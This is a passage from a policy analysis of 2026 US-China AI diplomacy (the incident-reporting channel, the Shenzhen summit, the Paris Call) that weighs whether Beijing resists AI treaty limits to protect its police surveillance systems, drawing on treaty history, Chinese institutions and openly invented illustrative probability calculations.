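The two governments were already preparing to talk. On 7 September China's foreign ministry would confirm only that they were in contact about AI, Shao and Feng reported for Xinhua in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (2026). Two weeks later Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in New York for trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI a single sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism. Chinese and American diplomats had held separate talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, under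 President Biden.

The New York talks covered sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

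This arrangement does not limit what either country may build. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). There seems to be no public report that the November round took place.

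Beijing's acceptance of a weak agreement is little evidence of what it would refuse, because the American side seems to have expected little more. The agreement fits the idea that Beijing will talk as long as foreigners cannot inspect its computers, but Washington does not appear to have asked for inspections. American experts who favour talks had equally modest hopes when they discussed them at the Brookings Institution in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing", which could at first be limited to incidents already in the news. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought that experts could compare safety tests without either government accepting binding restraints. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable model at this stage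 and replied, "The short answer is no." He said that the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting of the year. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting was friendly but left the dispute over chips and export controls unresolved.

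Trump was the source of the news that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) relays an NBC interview in which he said that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he spoke against strong regulation of AI and said, "Frankly, I won't allow that."

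Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the fullest Chinese account, does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions.

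On 20 November, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) summarised Trump as saying that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint AI safety measures, which suggests that the measures did not yet exist. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the same day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024 Xi and Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither principle came with a way to check that the other side kept to it.

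The American and Chinese accounts of the two summits differ in several places.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue agreed in September | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| China's view of limits, 24 September | Trump: to leave AI "exactly where it is" is "China's position also" | Xi: AI development should always be "under human control" |
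| Guardrails, 19 November | Trump: both leaders want "at least minimum guardrails" | No mention in Xinhua's report |
| Military use of AI, November | Bessent: humans should always be involved | No mention in Xinhua's report |

The different names come from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls all of it "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' September texts, and the Chinese one keeps the ordinary term. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the new name. China's foreign ministry was more guarded, saying that it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). When American officials report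 that the leaders discussed "SI", they may mean any kind of AI, so such reports are not evidence that Xi has discussed the far more powerful systems that MIRI wants to prevent.

Trump's statements are also an unreliable guide to what Xi wants. In September he said that China and the US both opposed AI guardrails (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026), but eight weeks later he said Xi favoured them. Xi may have changed his position in between, or Trump may have been describing his own view both times. The Chinese texts are at least consistent. Xi wants human control in all of them and never proposes a limit on development.

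This is weak evidence that the Party wants a ban to protect itself. Xi raised loss of control at both summits while the American president was arguing against regulation, so the subject is now acceptable at the highest level. But promising "human control" commits China to very little. A government can make that promise while training ever larger models, and the phrase was already in the 2023 initiative.

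### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. China did not sign. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

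China's absence is only limited evidence of its motives, since the United States and most of the world's other governments did not sign either. Beijing has signed weaker texts of this kind before, including the declaration of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England and the statement of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, which Washington refused to sign. Outside testing might have deterred Beijing this time, but so might the small number of countries involved.

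A week later the foreign ministry did object to small groups, but in answer to a different question, about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and opposed ideological dividing lines and closed, exclusive circles (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The same objection might apply to the Paris Call, but Mao did not make that connection.

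### The reasons Beijing gives

Chinese officials have given much the same reasons for resisting limits on AI for three years. They want every country to be free to develop AI, they oppose American controls on chips, and they want rules that all countries help to write. They also invoke sovereignty, mostly to argue that no country should use AI to interfere in another's affairs. None of the Chinese statements described here gives policing or censorship as a reason.

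Xinhua's report on Shenzhen does mention policing, but in a separate passage about working with the United States. Xi praised joint efforts against drugs, illegal migration, and telephone and online fraud, and wanted to deepen them. The Ministry of Public Security handles much of this work, so although it has something to hide, it also stands to gain from good relations with Washington.

Of the reasons Beijing might give for refusing inspectors, sovereignty is the one most likely to conceal a wish to protect policing. In 2015 Xi told an internet conference in Wuzhen that each country had the right to choose its own model for regulating the internet. Chinese diplomats have since used this idea of "cyber sovereignty" to defend censorship against foreign criticism. They could easily extend it to computers used by the police, and refuse inspectors without mentioning surveillance.

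The Wuzhen speech also makes Beijing's present silence slightly more informative. Beijing has openly defended its control of the internet when it felt under attack, so if officials thought that limits on AI would take away their censorship tools, they would have a respectable way to say so. But they spoke up about the internet because foreign governments were criticising their censorship, and no government has yet proposed a limit on AI that threatens that censorship.

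### Growth, rivalry and distrust

Other motives, including economic growth, can account for everything Beijing has said so far. Beijing promised in its AI Plus plan to spread AI through the whole economy, so it would resist a freeze even if its police used no AI. A growth motive also fits its emphasis on an equal right to development and its choice of economic officials to lead the talks.

Rivalry with Washington is another motive. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". China has also been catching up. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May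 and 3 per cent in early October. Benchmarks are a narrow measure of ability, but if China's leaders believed these figures, they might expect to draw level within months, and would then have more to lose from a freeze than they had at the start of the year.

Distrust explains the timing of Beijing's sharpest statements. Beijing attacked Amodei's essay because it combined cooperation with chip controls, and Washington also combined the two when it tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new controls to strain relations further. Because Washington is restricting China's supply of chips while discussing safety, Beijing has reason to wonder whether a ban would be another way to restrict China.

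Beijing could also fear losing its surveillance tools, alongside all of these motives, but that fear isn't needed to explain the record. The explanations differ more in what they predict about future offers. If Washington lifted its chip controls and proposed equal limits, Chinese negotiators who mainly distrusted Washington should become more willing to sign. If their main concern were growth, they would still resist and ask for exemptions for industry. If they asked for looser limits on police models after the economic questions had been settled, that would be the best sign that surveillance mattered in its own right.

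### Why silence proves little

Few governments would announce that they oppose an international agreement because it might weaken their secret police. Doing so would offend the other parties, alarm their own citizens and show foreign intelligence services where to look. Chinese officials can instead cite development, sovereignty and objections to American chip controls, all of which have wide support among developing countries. They would probably cite these even if policing were their main concern.

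No government has adopted MIRI's draft or proposed a ban of its own, so nobody with authority has asked Chinese ministries for a decision. They may never have worked out how a ban would affect a police data centre, in which case they have no hidden motive.

A small calculation shows how little the silence should count. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that fear for police tools shapes Beijing's position, and that a government with this fear would mention it publicly 5 per cent of the time. A government without the fear would never mention it. After hearing nothing, the observer should lower the estimate to:

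(0.40 × 0.95) ÷ (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60) = 0.39

Silence in a formal negotiation would be more informative, because a government must then ask for what it wants or lose it. If a fearful government would request an exemption 60 per cent of the time, silence would lower the estimate from 40 per cent to:

(0.40 × 0.40) ÷ (0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60) = 0.21

The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two situations is real.

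Chinese negotiators might ask to add public safety to the activities that MIRI's draft allows to exceed the normal training limits. They might also seek a higher limit for the further training of government models, or try to keep chips used by the police off the register that the United States would receive. That last request would suggest that Beijing wanted secrecy more than capability. A request for a general national security exemption would be harder to interpret, because American intelligence agencies would want one too and because it could cover the police without naming them.

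### What earlier treaties suggest

China has previously had to choose between joining a treaty and protecting its police from outside scrutiny. When it ratified the UN convention against torture in 1988, it entered a reservation rejecting the treaty committee's power to investigate reports of systematic torture. The convention allows this, and several other countries did the same. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. That treaty bans arbitrary arrest and guarantees freedom of expression, so ratifying it would directly affect the police and censors.

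Beijing has been more willing to accept foreign inspectors in industry. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since received hundreds of inspections. Chemical plants hold commercial and sometimes military secrets but, unlike surveillance systems, they seldom hold files on dissidents.

These cases suggest that Beijing objects less to inspection than to foreigners examining how it treats its own people. They also suggest that it might sign an AI agreement with a reservation about police sites, or sign and then delay ratification for decades. MIRI's draft could not work on those terms, because the United States would have no way of knowing what the exempt computers were doing. But the two human rights treaties exist to protect citizens from the state, while inspectors under an AI agreement would look for large training runs. Chinese officials might treat it more like the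 chemical weapons treaty if they believed that inspectors would keep to that task.

### Who would advise on a treaty

Under Chinese law, the foreign ministry and other relevant departments prepare treaties, the State Council approves them, and the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies the important ones. The police and intelligence ministries have no formal veto at any of these stages. In practice the Party leadership, above all Xi, would decide.

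Many Chinese bodies would have an opinion on a ban. The commerce ministry would care about chips and exports, and the planning agency about the AI Plus plan. The armed forces and the ministries of state security and public security would want to protect their own computers. Xi also chairs the National Security Commission, a Party body that coordinates internal and external security. In 2023, the commission called for better security governance of AI.

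So far, economic officials have done the visible work. He Lifeng led the New York talks, and the commerce ministry reported on them. This may simply be because Bessent handles both trade and AI for the Americans, and He Lifeng is his usual counterpart. A less simple explanation is that the leadership sees AI diplomacy mainly as an economic matter. A dialogue about incidents also gives the police little to worry about. A treaty that put inspectors in data centres would involve the security ministries much earlier.

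The security services would probably be unable to block a treaty that Xi clearly wanted. The official who oversees the police, prosecutors and courts joined the Politburo in 2022, but nobody in that job has sat on its Standing Committee, the top leadership group, since 2012. The last to do so, Zhou Yongkang, received a life sentence for corruption in 2015. Xi has spent years making sure the security services cannot act as an independent power, and a minister who defied him over a treaty would be taking a serious risk.

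If Xi were undecided, the security ministries would have far more influence over a treaty. Other departments would need their help to say which police computers it covered and what an inspector might learn from them, and few outsiders could challenge the answer. The ministries could also insist on conditions that Washington was bound to refuse. After a treaty took effect, local police could be slow to declare their chips, much as they have been slow to share their files.

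The Ministry of State Security would have a further advantage because it would help judge whether the Americans were likely to cheat. In the invented example above, the Party preferred a ban as long as it put the chance that the Americans would cheat successfully below 46 per cent. If the ministry raised its estimate from 40 to 50 per cent, its advice would favour rejecting the treaty. The ministry would not have to mention its own computers, and Xi could not easily tell whether the new estimate came from intelligence about the Americans or from the ministry's wish to keep inspectors out.
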